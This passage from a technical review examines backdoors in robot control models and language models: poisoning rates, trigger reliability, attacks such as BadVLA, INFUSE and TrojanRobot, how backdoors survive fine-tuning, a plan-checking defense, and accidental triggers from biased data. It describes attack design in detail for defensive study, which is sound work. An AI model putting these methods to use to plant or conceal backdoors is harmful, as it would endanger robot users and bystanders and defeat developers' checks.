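The last figure matters most for anyone who accepts outside recordings, because the weights of popular base models are public and a contributor could tune a trigger without access to the developer's training run. But Huang and colleagues ran the training themselves, on the model they had tuned the trigger for. They didn't test whether the trigger still works when someone else trains a different model on the same episodes.

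This is consistent with DropVLA's near-perfect results at a third of the poisoning rate. A few examples can teach a policy to react to a cue, but five demonstrations are very few for learning a whole second task. The attacker's task may be easier than the robot's real job. In Huang's tests on a real robot arm, the backdoored robot completed its hardest ordinary task in 30% of runs, but with the trigger present it completed the attacker's task in 70%.

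### A fixed number or a fixed share

Bühler and Schutera's estimate of about 230 poisoned episodes for SmolVLA's original training set assumes that an attack needs a fixed share of the data. At that share, a dataset of a million episodes would require about 10,000. If an attack needs a fixed number, the three poisoned episodes from their experiment might be enough for either dataset. A larger dataset would then be easier to poison, because it has more contributors and the attacker's few episodes are harder to find.

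The robot experiments each kept the amount of clean data roughly constant, so the number of poisoned episodes and their share of the data rose together. The experiments therefore can't separate the two effects.

The best evidence comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

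Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, regardless of the amount of harmless data. In their pretraining tests, further training on only clean data weakened a backdoor. INFUSE, an attack on VLAs, is designed to survive that kind of retraining.

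Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model that they fine-tuned on 5,000 such lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never when it didn't. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, and training on 20 times as many produced German in at most 4% of answers.

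Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples provide contrast. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model can learn to associate the German with either one, and training favors the task. Clean examples of the same task have no German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

They illustrate the idea with a regression model. In a minimal version, a model predicts the strength of a behavior as $au + bv$ when the task and the trigger are both present. Here $a$ and $b$ are the prominence of the task and the trigger in the input, and $u$ and $v$ are the weights to learn. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean examples, training minimizes

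$$m(1-au-bv)^2 + n(au)^2 + \lambda(u^2+v^2)$$

The last term penalizes large weights. The effect of the trigger by itself is $bv$, and solving for it gives

$$bv = \frac{mb^2}{m(a^2+b^2)+\lambda} \ \text{ for } n=0, \qquad bv \to \frac{mb^2}{mb^2+\lambda} \ \text{ as } n \to \infty$$

With $a=3$, $b=1$ and $\lambda=100$, 1,000 poisoned examples give the trigger an effect of 0.10 without clean data and 0.91 with a large amount of it. With 10 poisoned examples, the effect is 0.09 even with unlimited clean data. Once there is enough clean data, the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples and no longer on their share of the dataset.

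Clarke and colleagues also found such a minimum in practice. They trained a model to give obsolete bird names to one user, which made it adopt a 19th-century persona. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the persona appeared in 77% of answers to that user. With 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of the same size, it appeared in 8%.

Robot datasets usually contain this kind of contrast already, because a poisoned episode often has the same instruction and surroundings as dozens of clean ones. The comparison is limited because a poisoned demonstration shows the payload directly, while in most of these language experiments the behavior of interest never appears openly in the training data.

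How long a developer trains may also decide whether number or share matters. Over a whole training run, the model meets poisoned examples

$$E = S\,B\,q$$

times, where $S$ is the number of updates, $B$ is the number of examples in each update and $q$ is the poisoned share of the examples. If training goes through the dataset once, as pretraining of a language model roughly does, $S$ grows with the dataset and $E$ is just the number of poisoned examples. Robot researchers often fix the number of updates in advance. If a developer does so and then adds clean data until the dataset is ten times as large, each poisoned episode comes up a tenth as often. The attack might weaken for that reason alone.

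The 250-document figure doesn't convert directly to a number of episodes either. Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), while an episode consists of many nearly identical moments from one scene.

For a simple payload, such as stopping or dropping something, a developer should assume that a large dataset offers little protection by itself. Substituting a whole task is harder. GoBA's results at 1% suggest that the attacker needs poisoned episodes for many of the tasks where the trigger should work, and a more varied dataset would require more of them.

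### Where triggers fail

A poisoned policy responds to whatever separated the poisoned episodes from the clean ones during training, which may not be the feature the attacker intended. A learned trigger is therefore less exact than the trigger of a digital hardware trojan, which is usually a specific condition, such as a certain value in a certain part of the circuit.

Trigger words were unreliable at low poisoning rates. Xu and colleagues trained three policies for each combination of trigger and rate. The table shows the average share of runs in which the gripper opened.

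| Poisoning rate | Visual trigger | Word in the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.67% | 100% |
| 1.25% | 99.83% | 66.67% |
| 0.31% | 98.67% | 31.17% |

The averages for words are misleading because a word apparently either became a trigger or didn't, depending on chance in training. At 1.25%, the standard deviation across the three policies was 57 percentage points, which fits two policies near 100% and one near zero. At 0.31%, the spread fits one success and two failures. The word also failed to carry over to the Goal tasks, where it worked in one of 138 runs. When Xu and colleagues trained a policy with both triggers, it relied on the visual one. Removing the word made no difference, but removing the visual trigger reduced success from 100% to 1%.

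Li and colleagues got the opposite result with BackdoorVLA at a 4% poisoning rate. A phrase alone succeeded as a trigger in 66.7% of runs, an object alone in 46.2%, and the two together in 58.4%. The object trigger did worst on the Goal group, where it succeeded in 5.3% of runs on OpenVLA. The higher poisoning rate probably explains part of the disagreement, since word triggers also worked for Xu and colleagues at 5%. The payloads also differed, and a trigger that is enough to open a gripper may not sustain a long sequence of movements.

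The trigger word's position seems to matter less. Bühler and Schutera put it at the front of every poisoned instruction, but the robot also failed every run when the word came in the middle or at the end. In those cases, the arm's predicted movements stayed slightly closer to normal.

Visual triggers are sensitive to position. In Xu's poisoned episodes, the trigger was a mark that always appeared in the same part of the image. Changing its shape, size or opacity had no effect on the attack. Moving it to the center cut the attack's success rate from 99.5% to 0.5%, while moving it to another corner reduced it to 85.5%. This sensitivity may also explain the poor result on the real arm, where the trigger object stayed still but its place in the image shifted as the robot moved.

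GoBA's physical triggers had other weaknesses. A policy trained with a box of one size did not respond to boxes of other sizes, with a single exception, so a tester who guesses the trigger almost correctly may see nothing unusual. Extra boxes also made the attack less reliable. Adding a second box reduced the success rate from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third close to the original reduced it to 27.2%. In some runs the arm swung back and forth between boxes, and in others it picked one up and stopped.

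*State Backdoor* reports that real cameras weaken visual triggers in general. Its comparison includes two earlier attacks with visible triggers, BadVLA and TrojanRobot, which both need access to the model as well as the data. They made the robot fail in 80% to 89% of triggered runs on the three shorter groups of simulated tasks, but in 36% to 76% on a real arm. Changes in lighting, viewpoint and background probably all contributed to the drop.

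The paper's own attack is triggered by the arm's starting position rather than by anything the camera sees. Whoever activates it must be able to set that position, as a maintenance technician could. The researchers recorded 100 episodes for each of five tasks on a real arm and trained five types of policy at a 10% poisoning rate. The robot failed in 89.5% to 98.3% of triggered runs, and poisoning lowered the success rate in untriggered runs by at most four percentage points.

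Those figures count any failure as a success for the attacker, and the paper gives no result for an unpoisoned policy starting from the same position. Such a policy might also fail if no demonstration began there. On the long simulated tasks, two of the backdoored policies failed 43% to 46% of runs with the trigger and 52% to 54% of runs without it, so the trigger had no visible effect.

A second test in the paper provides better evidence that the policies learned the position. The researchers proposed using the backdoor as a watermark to detect models trained on their dataset. They started trained models from candidate positions and ranked the positions by how strongly the planted behavior appeared. The true trigger position ranked first 97.3% of the time. Checking images and instructions would not reveal this trigger, but checking the arm's recorded joint positions might, because about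 ten episodes per task would start from the same unusual pose.

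## Backdoors inherited from pretrained models and adapters

A company that records and checks every demonstration itself can still ship a backdoored robot, because it usually fine-tunes a model that someone else trained, and that model may already contain a backdoor. Few companies could pretrain their own model, since that takes thousands of hours of recordings.

A backdoor in the publisher's weights may survive if the buyer fine-tunes them on clean data. In published tests, fine-tuning removed some backdoors and hardly affected others, depending largely on which part of the model held them.

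### What a publisher controls

An attacker who publishes a model, unlike one who only contributes episodes, chooses the data, the loss, which parts of the model to train and when to stop. The publisher can also test the backdoor before release and start again if it fails or damages normal performance. This control helps a lot. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack by Huang and colleagues, who ran the training themselves, succeeded several times as often as attacks that used only data. But the publisher doesn't know which robot, tasks or recordings a downstream user will choose, and can't change the model after release.

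*BadVLA* (2025) assumes the attacker is a company that trains vision-language-action models (VLAs) for customers and so controls the training. The attack changes how the model's vision component represents a scene containing the trigger. It lowered the cosine similarity between representations of a scene with and without the trigger from 0.98 to 0.21, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The rest of the model learned to act only on normal representations, so the altered one disrupts the robot's movements. The attack doesn't need any wrong actions in the training data, so an audit of the recorded movements would find nothing odd.

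The researchers tested three triggers on four groups of LIBERO tasks. With the trigger present, the backdoored OpenVLA policy failed every run in ten of the twelve combinations and succeeded in 5% of runs in the other two. An untampered policy succeeded in at least 93% of runs in the same scenes, so the trigger objects alone don't explain the failures. Without the trigger, the backdoored policy's success rate was at most five percentage points below normal. When triggered, the arm starts out normally, then drifts off course and misses its grasp. The study didn't test whether such a backdoor could make the robot carry out a task chosen by the attacker.

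*BadVLA* measures attack success with a formula that later work also uses:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{s_\tau}{\hat{s}_\tau}\right)\frac{s}{\hat{s}}\right)$$

Here $s$ and $s_\tau$ are the backdoored policy's task success rates without and with the trigger, and $\hat{s}$ and $\hat{s}_\tau$ are the same rates for an untampered policy. The first factor is the proportion of normal success that the trigger removes. The second lowers the score if the attack also made the policy worse at ordinary tasks. The formula corrects for tasks the robot would have failed anyway, but any additional failure still counts as a success for the attacker.

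### Does BadVLA survive fine-tuning?

BadVLA backdoored policies on one LIBERO group and then fine-tuned them on clean data from another, covering all twelve pairs. Before fine-tuning, the policies failed every run on the new group. Afterwards, they succeeded in an average of 91% of untriggered runs, and the attack success rate averaged 93%, ranging from 71% to 100%. All twelve rates match what the formula gives if the robot failed every triggered run, so the low ones reflect policies that were still mediocre at their ordinary tasks, not a weaker trigger.

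Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same attack in *Inject Once Survive Later*. They planted backdoors while training on the 90 LIBERO tasks outside the four usual groups, then fine-tuned on clean data from those four groups. BadVLA's attack success rate on OpenVLA averaged only 31.7%, and the robot completed 54% to 68% of triggered runs. The attack success rate was 45.2% on π0.5 and 36.6% on a real arm.

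The two tests started from differently trained models, which may explain part of the gap. How long the fine-tuning runs and which parts of the model it can change probably matter too. Zhou, Wei and colleagues were also presenting a rival attack, so they had less reason to make BadVLA perform as well as it could. A buyer shouldn't rely on either figure, because a backdoor that one company's fine-tuning removes may survive another's.

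### Where a backdoor can outlast fine-tuning

Clean fine-tuning teaches the policy to act correctly in the scenes it contains. If the trigger never appears there, nothing in the loss directly penalizes the payload. The backdoor weakens only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. For small changes, the effect on the payload is approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x \oplus \tau) \approx \sum_m \nabla_{\theta_m} \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x \oplus \tau) \cdot \Delta\theta_m$$

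where $b$ is the attacker's chosen action and $x \oplus \tau$ is the triggered input. The sum runs over the parts $m$ of the model. The gradient shows how strongly the payload depends on the weights of each part, and $\Delta\theta_m$ is how far fine-tuning moves those weights. If the payload depends mainly on parts that barely move, fine-tuning will barely affect it.

Fine-tuning barely changes some parts of a VLA. Zhou, Wei and colleagues compared OpenVLA's weights before and after fine-tuning on several sets of simulated and real recordings. The vision and language components, and the layer connecting them, changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce actions and read the arm's joint positions. This makes sense, since a new robot needs different movements but everyday objects look the same.

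Their attack, INFUSE, uses this difference. The attack success rate after clean fine-tuning was 95.3% with the backdoor in the stable parts of the model, 42.2% with it spread over the whole model, and 10.8% with it in the parts that change most. The table gives INFUSE's results on several models after the user's fine-tuning, averaged over the tasks in each test. SimplerEnv is another simulated benchmark.

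| Model and test | Clean success, untampered model | Clean success, backdoored model | Task success with the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 96% | 95% | 3% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 97% | 91% | 8% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 43% | 41% | 1% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA variant, real Franka arm | 29% | 28% | 5% | 79.8% |

The 79.8% rate on the real arm reflects a drop in task success from 28% to 5%, so it should not be read as near-total control. The robot usually failed even without the trigger, and someone watching it would struggle to tell a triggered failure from an ordinary one.

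The figures also don't show that the attacker's intended movements survived. Zhou, Wei and colleagues plot one example in which fine-tuning only partly returned the arm's path to normal. A robot that follows half of the attacker's path may still fail its task, so a payload meant only to disrupt the task can still work after more damage than one that requires precise movements.

Training the stable parts harder might remove more of a backdoor, but it could also damage the general vision and language abilities they contain, which are the reason to use a pretrained model.

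### Robots built from separate modules

Some robots use several models instead of a single VLA. A language model turns the instruction into a list of steps, a vision model finds the objects, and other software moves the arm. These modules may come from different suppliers, and one compromised module can be enough to redirect the robot.

*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of this kind called TrojanRobot. The attacker supplies a module that handles the planner's requests to the vision model, such as "find the cup." When a trigger object is in view, the module changes which object the vision model looks for. The attacker needs no access to the robot's other models or their training data.

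In one version of the attack, the attacker fine-tunes a small vision-language model. The stronger version needs no training, because a large model follows hidden instructions that the attacker wrote in advance. The stronger version isn't strictly a backdoor as defined here, since the model didn't learn the behavior in training, but it looks the same to the customer because the service works normally until the trigger appears.

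Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen outcome. The three forms of the stronger attack succeeded in 86% to 90% of triggered runs in simulation, but in 35% to 56% on a real arm. The trained version succeeded in 38% in simulation and 17% on the real arm. Success on the real arm also depended on the robot's own vision model. An attack that sent the arm to a chosen object succeeded in 83% of runs with one vision model and in none with another, but the robot completed only 31% of ordinary tasks with that second model.

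A backdoor can also be planted in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that adapts a large model to a particular job. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025) used a type of adapter called a soft prompt, in this case 64 learned vectors that the language model receives along with the user's instruction. The language model itself stays unchanged on a central server. An attacker who trains the adapter or supplies its training data can plant a backdoor without changing the main model, so checking that model's weights would not reveal it.

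The researchers attacked household task planners based on seven language models. When the request included a trigger word, the plans contained 97% to 100% of the attacker's steps, and harmful steps almost never appeared otherwise. For five of the models, they also ran the untriggered plans in a simulator, where average task success was slightly higher after the attack than before. Success on individual tasks sometimes rose or fell by more than 30 percentage points, so testing only one or two tasks could be misleading. They also had a real robot act out a harmful plan with a toy knife and a toy hand, which showed that the plan could be carried out but not how often the attack would work.

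The attack is easier to discover when its triggers are chosen carelessly. When the researchers trained a planner to respond to ten hand-picked trigger words, unrelated words set off the payload up to 71.6% of the time, so testers trying random words would probably notice. With more carefully selected triggers, unrelated words set it off at most 2.5% of the time.

Adapters can make a backdoor easier to remove. If the main model is clean, a company can discard a suspect adapter and train a new one on data it trusts, but only while the adapter remains separate. Huang and colleagues also trained their backdoor with adapters, but merged them into the policy's weights before handing it over, so there was no separate adapter to discard.

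### Checking the robot's plan

A modular robot's plan is usually readable text, so another model can check it before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a defense from much of the same Binghamton team, gives a language model the plan and a description of the relevant objects, and has it judge whether each step is malicious. The language model updates the description after each safe step, which helps it detect harm that builds up gradually. For example, a plan might have the robot put medicine in a box and throw the box away several steps later.

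To test the defense, the researchers started with 750 ordinary household plans and inserted harmful behaviors from a set of 91 they wrote. They compared step-by-step checking with showing the judge the whole plan. In the table, precision is the share of flagged plans that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious plans that the judge flagged.

| Judge | Precision, whole plan | Recall, whole plan | Precision, step by step | Recall, step by step |
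|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.902 | 0.940 | 0.807 | 0.924 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.963 | 0.855 | 0.754 | 0.856 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.929 | 0.955 | 0.689 | 0.946 |

For these three judges, step-by-step checking mostly added false alarms. They sometimes flagged a harmless step, such as walking toward a trash can, because of what might come next. Step-by-step checking helped three other judges by raising their recall. When shown the whole plan at once, Llama 3.3 70B caught 79% of malicious plans, while Mixtral and Phi-4 caught only about half. All six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may do better.

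Precision also depends on how common malicious plans are. If half of all plans were malicious, Grok-3-mini's figures would imply a false rejection rate of about 7% when it checks whole plans and 43% when it checks them step by step. A real robot would rarely receive a malicious plan, so nearly all of its alarms would be false with either method.

Altaweel and colleagues inserted the harmful steps themselves and didn't test the defense on plans from a backdoored planner. MuTRAP's short, openly harmful plans resemble the easier cases in Altaweel and colleagues' test set. TrojanRobot would be harder to catch because it changes the request after the planner has finished, so the judge could approve a harmless plan and miss the attack. A VLA that turns images directly into movements produces no plan for the judge to read. The defense also needs a trustworthy judge, which is usually another model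 from an outside publisher.

### Fine-tuning as a remedy

Fine-tuning on clean data can still erase a backdoor that depends on the parts of the model that change most. In tests by Zhou, Wei and colleagues, a simple data-poisoning attack had a success rate of only 7.8% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is much less reliable against a publisher who expects it and places the backdoor in parts that change less.

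Fine-tuning also fails to remove a backdoor if the buyer can't change the weights that contain it. Many developers save memory by freezing the pretrained weights and training only an adapter, which might suppress a backdoor but leaves those weights unchanged. A customer who uses a hosted model may have no access to its weights at all. Wang and colleagues could fine-tune the trained version of TrojanRobot, but not the stronger version, which ran on a hosted model. Fine-tuning the trained version reduced the module's rate of correct responses to the trigger only from 31.5% to 26.7%, while its accuracy on clean inputs rose from 85% to 100%.

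The buyer's recordings might work better against a backdoor if they happened to include the trigger, because many correct demonstrations with the trigger object in view would train the policy to ignore it. Buyers don't know what the trigger is, but recording with a wide variety of objects in view would improve their chances of including it. The INFUSE tests don't show how much including the trigger would help, because their fine-tuning data never contained it.

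A buyer can't tell from ordinary testing whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor. On LIBERO's Object group, a policy backdoored with INFUSE and then fine-tuned completed 98.0% of runs without the trigger, compared with 98.1% for the untampered policy. With the trigger in view, the backdoored policy completed none, while the untampered policy completed 96.6%.

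## Biased demonstrations that create triggers by accident

A policy can acquire a trigger without an attacker. Training favors any feature that helps predict the operator's movements, including features that are in the data only because of who recorded which demonstrations, and where.

Suppose several laboratories pool 1,000 episodes of a two-armed robot putting a cup on a shelf. Only Lab A owns a red cup, and its only operator is left-handed and always uses the robot's left arm. Operators at the other labs use the left arm about 5% of the time.

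| Laboratory and cup | Left arm | Right arm | Share using the left arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A, red cup | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Lab A, other cups | 0 | 0 | no data |
| Other labs, red cup | 0 | 0 | no data |
| Other labs, other cups | 47 | 893 | 5% |

From these counts,

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{red}) = \frac{60}{60} = 1, \qquad P(\text{left} \mid \text{not red}) = \frac{47}{940} = 0.05$$

A policy could learn to use the left arm whenever it sees a red cup, or whenever it sees Lab A's walls. Both rules fit the data equally well because the cup and the walls always appear together. If a customer puts a red cup in a new kitchen, the situation matches the third row of the table, where there are no data. A policy that learned the color will reach with its left arm, perhaps through a space where someone is standing.

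More data will help only if it includes the missing combinations. Another 10,000 episodes with blue cups would leave $P(\text{left} \mid \text{red})$ at 1. Sixty red-cup episodes from other laboratories, three of them with the left arm, would lower it to 63/120, or 52.5%. Lab A's walls would still predict the left arm perfectly until someone at Lab A recorded an episode with the right arm.

Clean data of the wrong kind might even strengthen the link, as Clarke and colleagues found with language models. They also trained a small image classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were mislabeled as 7, along with correctly labeled images of other digits. When they added the patch to test images of those other digits, the classifier called 9.8% of them 7. When the training set also included 9,000 correctly labeled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch,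 the figure rose to 60.5%. They didn't test robots, but blue-cup episodes could sharpen the contrast with red ones in the same way.

### Causal confusion

A policy suffers from causal confusion when it treats something that merely accompanies the operator's action as the cause of that action. The idea comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking well but drives badly, because on the road the light stays off until the model brakes.

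Ordinary validation doesn't reveal the problem, since held-out demonstrations contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in a video game, in which a model that also received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than a model without them, but had nearly twice as many collisions. When they displayed the player's previous action on the screen in their own Pong tests, the model's validation loss improved but its game score got worse.

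Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes many of these failures to feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover, but it also notes that a hidden common cause would harm the policy even with unlimited data. The red cup is an example of this second problem, because the operator's identity, which the policy never sees, determines both the arm and the cup.

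The brake-light model's fault is also easier for a tester to notice. It shows up in a short drive, because the model's own actions break the correlation. The red cup stays correlated with Lab A until somebody moves it, so the policy could pass every test in Lab A.

There is no general fix for this problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses one common form, in which a policy learns to repeat its previous action. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) list many other forms and conclude that each has needed either its own fix or the labor-intensive process of asking the expert for corrections while the policy runs.

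### Shortcuts in pooled datasets

Shortcut learning is a broader term for relying on a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is irrelevant to the task. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found it in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of these datasets, the policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task found only in a different dataset.

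The components of Open X-Embodiment have little in common, with only 165 of its 182,158 tasks appearing in more than one. Individual components also contain accidental correlations. In one from Berkeley, the background changed as people moved around, and those changes coincided with changes of task.

Xing and colleagues measure the resulting correlation with normalized mutual information. For two equally large datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, it is

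$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $u$ is the task and $v$ is the viewpoint. $I(u,v)$ is the information that one gives about the other, and the entropy $H$ measures the variety of each. Both quantities are in bits. $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, added across the datasets. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the correlation is perfect. With eight tasks and eight viewpoints in each dataset, all equally common, $C$ is 12 and the measure falls to 0.25.

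That drop can be misleading. The viewpoint still identifies the dataset, so it gives one bit of information about the task by ruling out half of the 16 possibilities. Variety makes that bit a smaller part of the total, but the datasets have to overlap to remove it.

Overlap can work well, as a test on a real arm showed. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. The policy succeeded in 20% of runs and had a shortcut score of 0.6 (a higher score means it more often did the task associated with the viewpoint). After they added a third object filmed from both viewpoints, the score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. Artificially generated views helped less, with a score of 0.15 and 55% success.

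Adding variety to the demonstrations can make a policy worse if the tasks don't share the variations. In simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, and the success of MiniVLA, a small VLA, fell to zero in the swapped tests. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, confirmed the basic effect with another model, which never completed the instructed task after a swap and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They then trained the model to predict features of the coming scene that stay the same when the viewpoint or background changes, which reduced the score to 0.05 and raised success to 58%.

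Whether biased demonstrations create a trigger depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each shown from a different viewpoint. When the viewpoints were swapped, π0 and π0.5 followed the viewpoint in 99% to 100% of runs and SmolVLA in none. But SmolVLA completed only 10% of the swapped tasks, so avoiding the shortcut didn't make it reliable.

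They also ran the closest test of the red cup case. A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In training, the cup was always purple for the left and green for the right. In a second version, the purple-cup episodes also had a blue towel in the background. The table shows what happened when the cues no longer matched the instruction, with 40 runs per row. SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with an older vision-language model.

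| Cue in training | Model | Followed the cue | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup color | SmolVLA | 0% | 77.5% |
| Cup color | SmolVLA-V1 | 17.5% | 57.5% |
| Cup color and background | SmolVLA | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Cup color and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% |

Color alone was a weak trigger, which suggests that Lab A's walls would be more likely than its cup to make the policy use the left arm. But Gerigk and colleagues trained each model only once per condition, and their instructions stated the correct side. An instruction to put the cup on the shelf doesn't specify which arm to use, so it can't correct a policy that picks the wrong one.

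### How recording habits become robot behavior

**Camera position.** A dataset filmed from one position causes a simpler problem than a swapped viewpoint. The robot fails when the camera moves, but it doesn't switch to a second task, because the data doesn't link one to another view. In *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026), a policy trained on one view succeeded in 54% of runs from that view and in 5% to 7% from two others. A policy trained on five views succeeded in 66% to 77% of runs from the same three positions.

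A policy can learn differences between the operators who record its demonstrations. *TRIP-Bag* (2026) describes a portable recording station where operators split a plastic egg with two arms, and each operator brought the arms together in a different area. One operator's area also shifted between locations, largely because the equipment stood at a different height and changed their posture. Recording location and movement can therefore become correlated even when a single careful operator records everything.

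Policies reproduce much of what operators do unnecessarily. The Maniformer team's *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes policies trained on 100 demonstrations of moving blocks, with pauses and detours in up to 80% of them. The policies kept about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. In another test, operators chose which arm to use based on where they knew a block was, before the robot's cameras could see it. Policies trained on those demonstrations chose the correct arm 50% to 53% of the time, no better than chance. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the trained policy chose correctly every time. An operator's left-handedness would be a similarly hidden reason for choosing an arm, but the team didn't test it.

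*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally otherwise. The training set contained both movements equally often, so counting them would not have revealed that most of the horizontal pulls had a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy succeeded only 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally when it should have pulled vertically and dropping the upper book. Success rose to 84% after the researchers traced the failures to particular demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

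**Missing recoveries.** In the demonstrations used in *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026), the robot always lifted after closing its gripper, so closing the gripper became a cue to lift. When the researchers made the gripper close on nothing, a fine-tuned π0.5 still lifted in 82% of 50 trials. Doubling the number of demonstrations lowered the rate only to 80%. Adding recordings of random movements and failed attempts, labeled with what the robot actually did, reduced it to 44%. Combining these recordings with more detailed instructions and distracting objects in the wrist camera's view reduced it to 24%. The researchers caution, however, that relabeling can't teach a recovery that nobody recorded.

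Xing and colleagues describe robot scenes as mostly indoor tabletops, and their measures of variety use image features, which don't identify whose homes appear. If a kind of home never appears in the demonstrations, they don't determine what the robot will do there, and its behavior may depend on a superficial resemblance to one of the recorded laboratories. The viewpoint and background experiments make that plausible, but they didn't compare different kinds of homes or test robots around people missing from the data.

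### Accident or sabotage

If an attacker had recorded Lab A's 60 episodes, the table of counts would look exactly the same. For a dataset $D$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{sabotage} \mid D)}{P(\text{accident} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{sabotage})}{P(D \mid \text{accident})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{sabotage})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

If an attacker imitates a careless laboratory, the recordings are about as likely under an attack as under an accident, so the first ratio on the right is close to 1. The recordings then barely change the odds that the bias was deliberate, and any evidence of intent has to come from other sources.

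In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a defender of an image classifier can't distinguish planted triggers from natural features without assuming something about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and kept the correct labels, which made the model more likely to classify other animals with hats as cats. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger in ImageNet, a standard image collection, without any tampering.

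Attackers can exploit such accidents. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that public image collections contain enough pictures of objects appearing together for someone to train a physical trigger by changing the labels. In robot data, a person who selects episodes could create the red-cup pattern by leaving out the exceptions, and every remaining file would be genuine. An outsider might also discover an accidental trigger by experimenting with a finished policy. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, on a US intelligence research program about backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that they make the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear.

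A chip tester can reject a chip that departs from its specification, whether or not anyone meant harm. Lifting a red cup with the left arm violates no specification, but a robot developer can investigate by asking Lab A to record some blue cups. A left-handed operator would probably use the left arm for those too. If the left arm appeared only with the red cup, handedness would no longer explain it. An attacker could use the left arm for every cup to appear left-handed, but the cup's color would then be a less distinctive cue.

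The remedy also depends on whether the trigger was an accident or sabotage. If it was an accident, the 60 episodes are still valid demonstrations, and the developer should add red cups in other places and right-arm movements in Lab A. If it was sabotage, the developer should remove the episodes and trace everything else the contributor supplied, because new red-cup recordings might weaken the trigger the developer found but not others the same person planted. If the developer mistakes an accident for sabotage and removes the episodes, the dataset loses its only red cups.

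A developer who can't tell which it was can set the suspect episodes aside and have several people record replacements. This is easy for 60 episodes but would be much harder for the AI Robot Association's public dataset, most of which came from two sites.

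## How hardware trojans are detected, and which methods carry over

Engineers have looked for deliberate tampering in chips for about two decades. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, warned about the military's reliance on chips made abroad. Two years later DARPA, the department's research agency, began a program to detect tampered chips. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, later ran TrojAI, the program on backdoors in trained models.

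Confirmed hardware trojans are scarce, as are confirmed backdoors in robot policies. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues wrote that they knew of no trojan reported outside research. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) cites documented backdoors in military-grade programmable chips, but detection studies rely on trojans that researchers planted or simulated.

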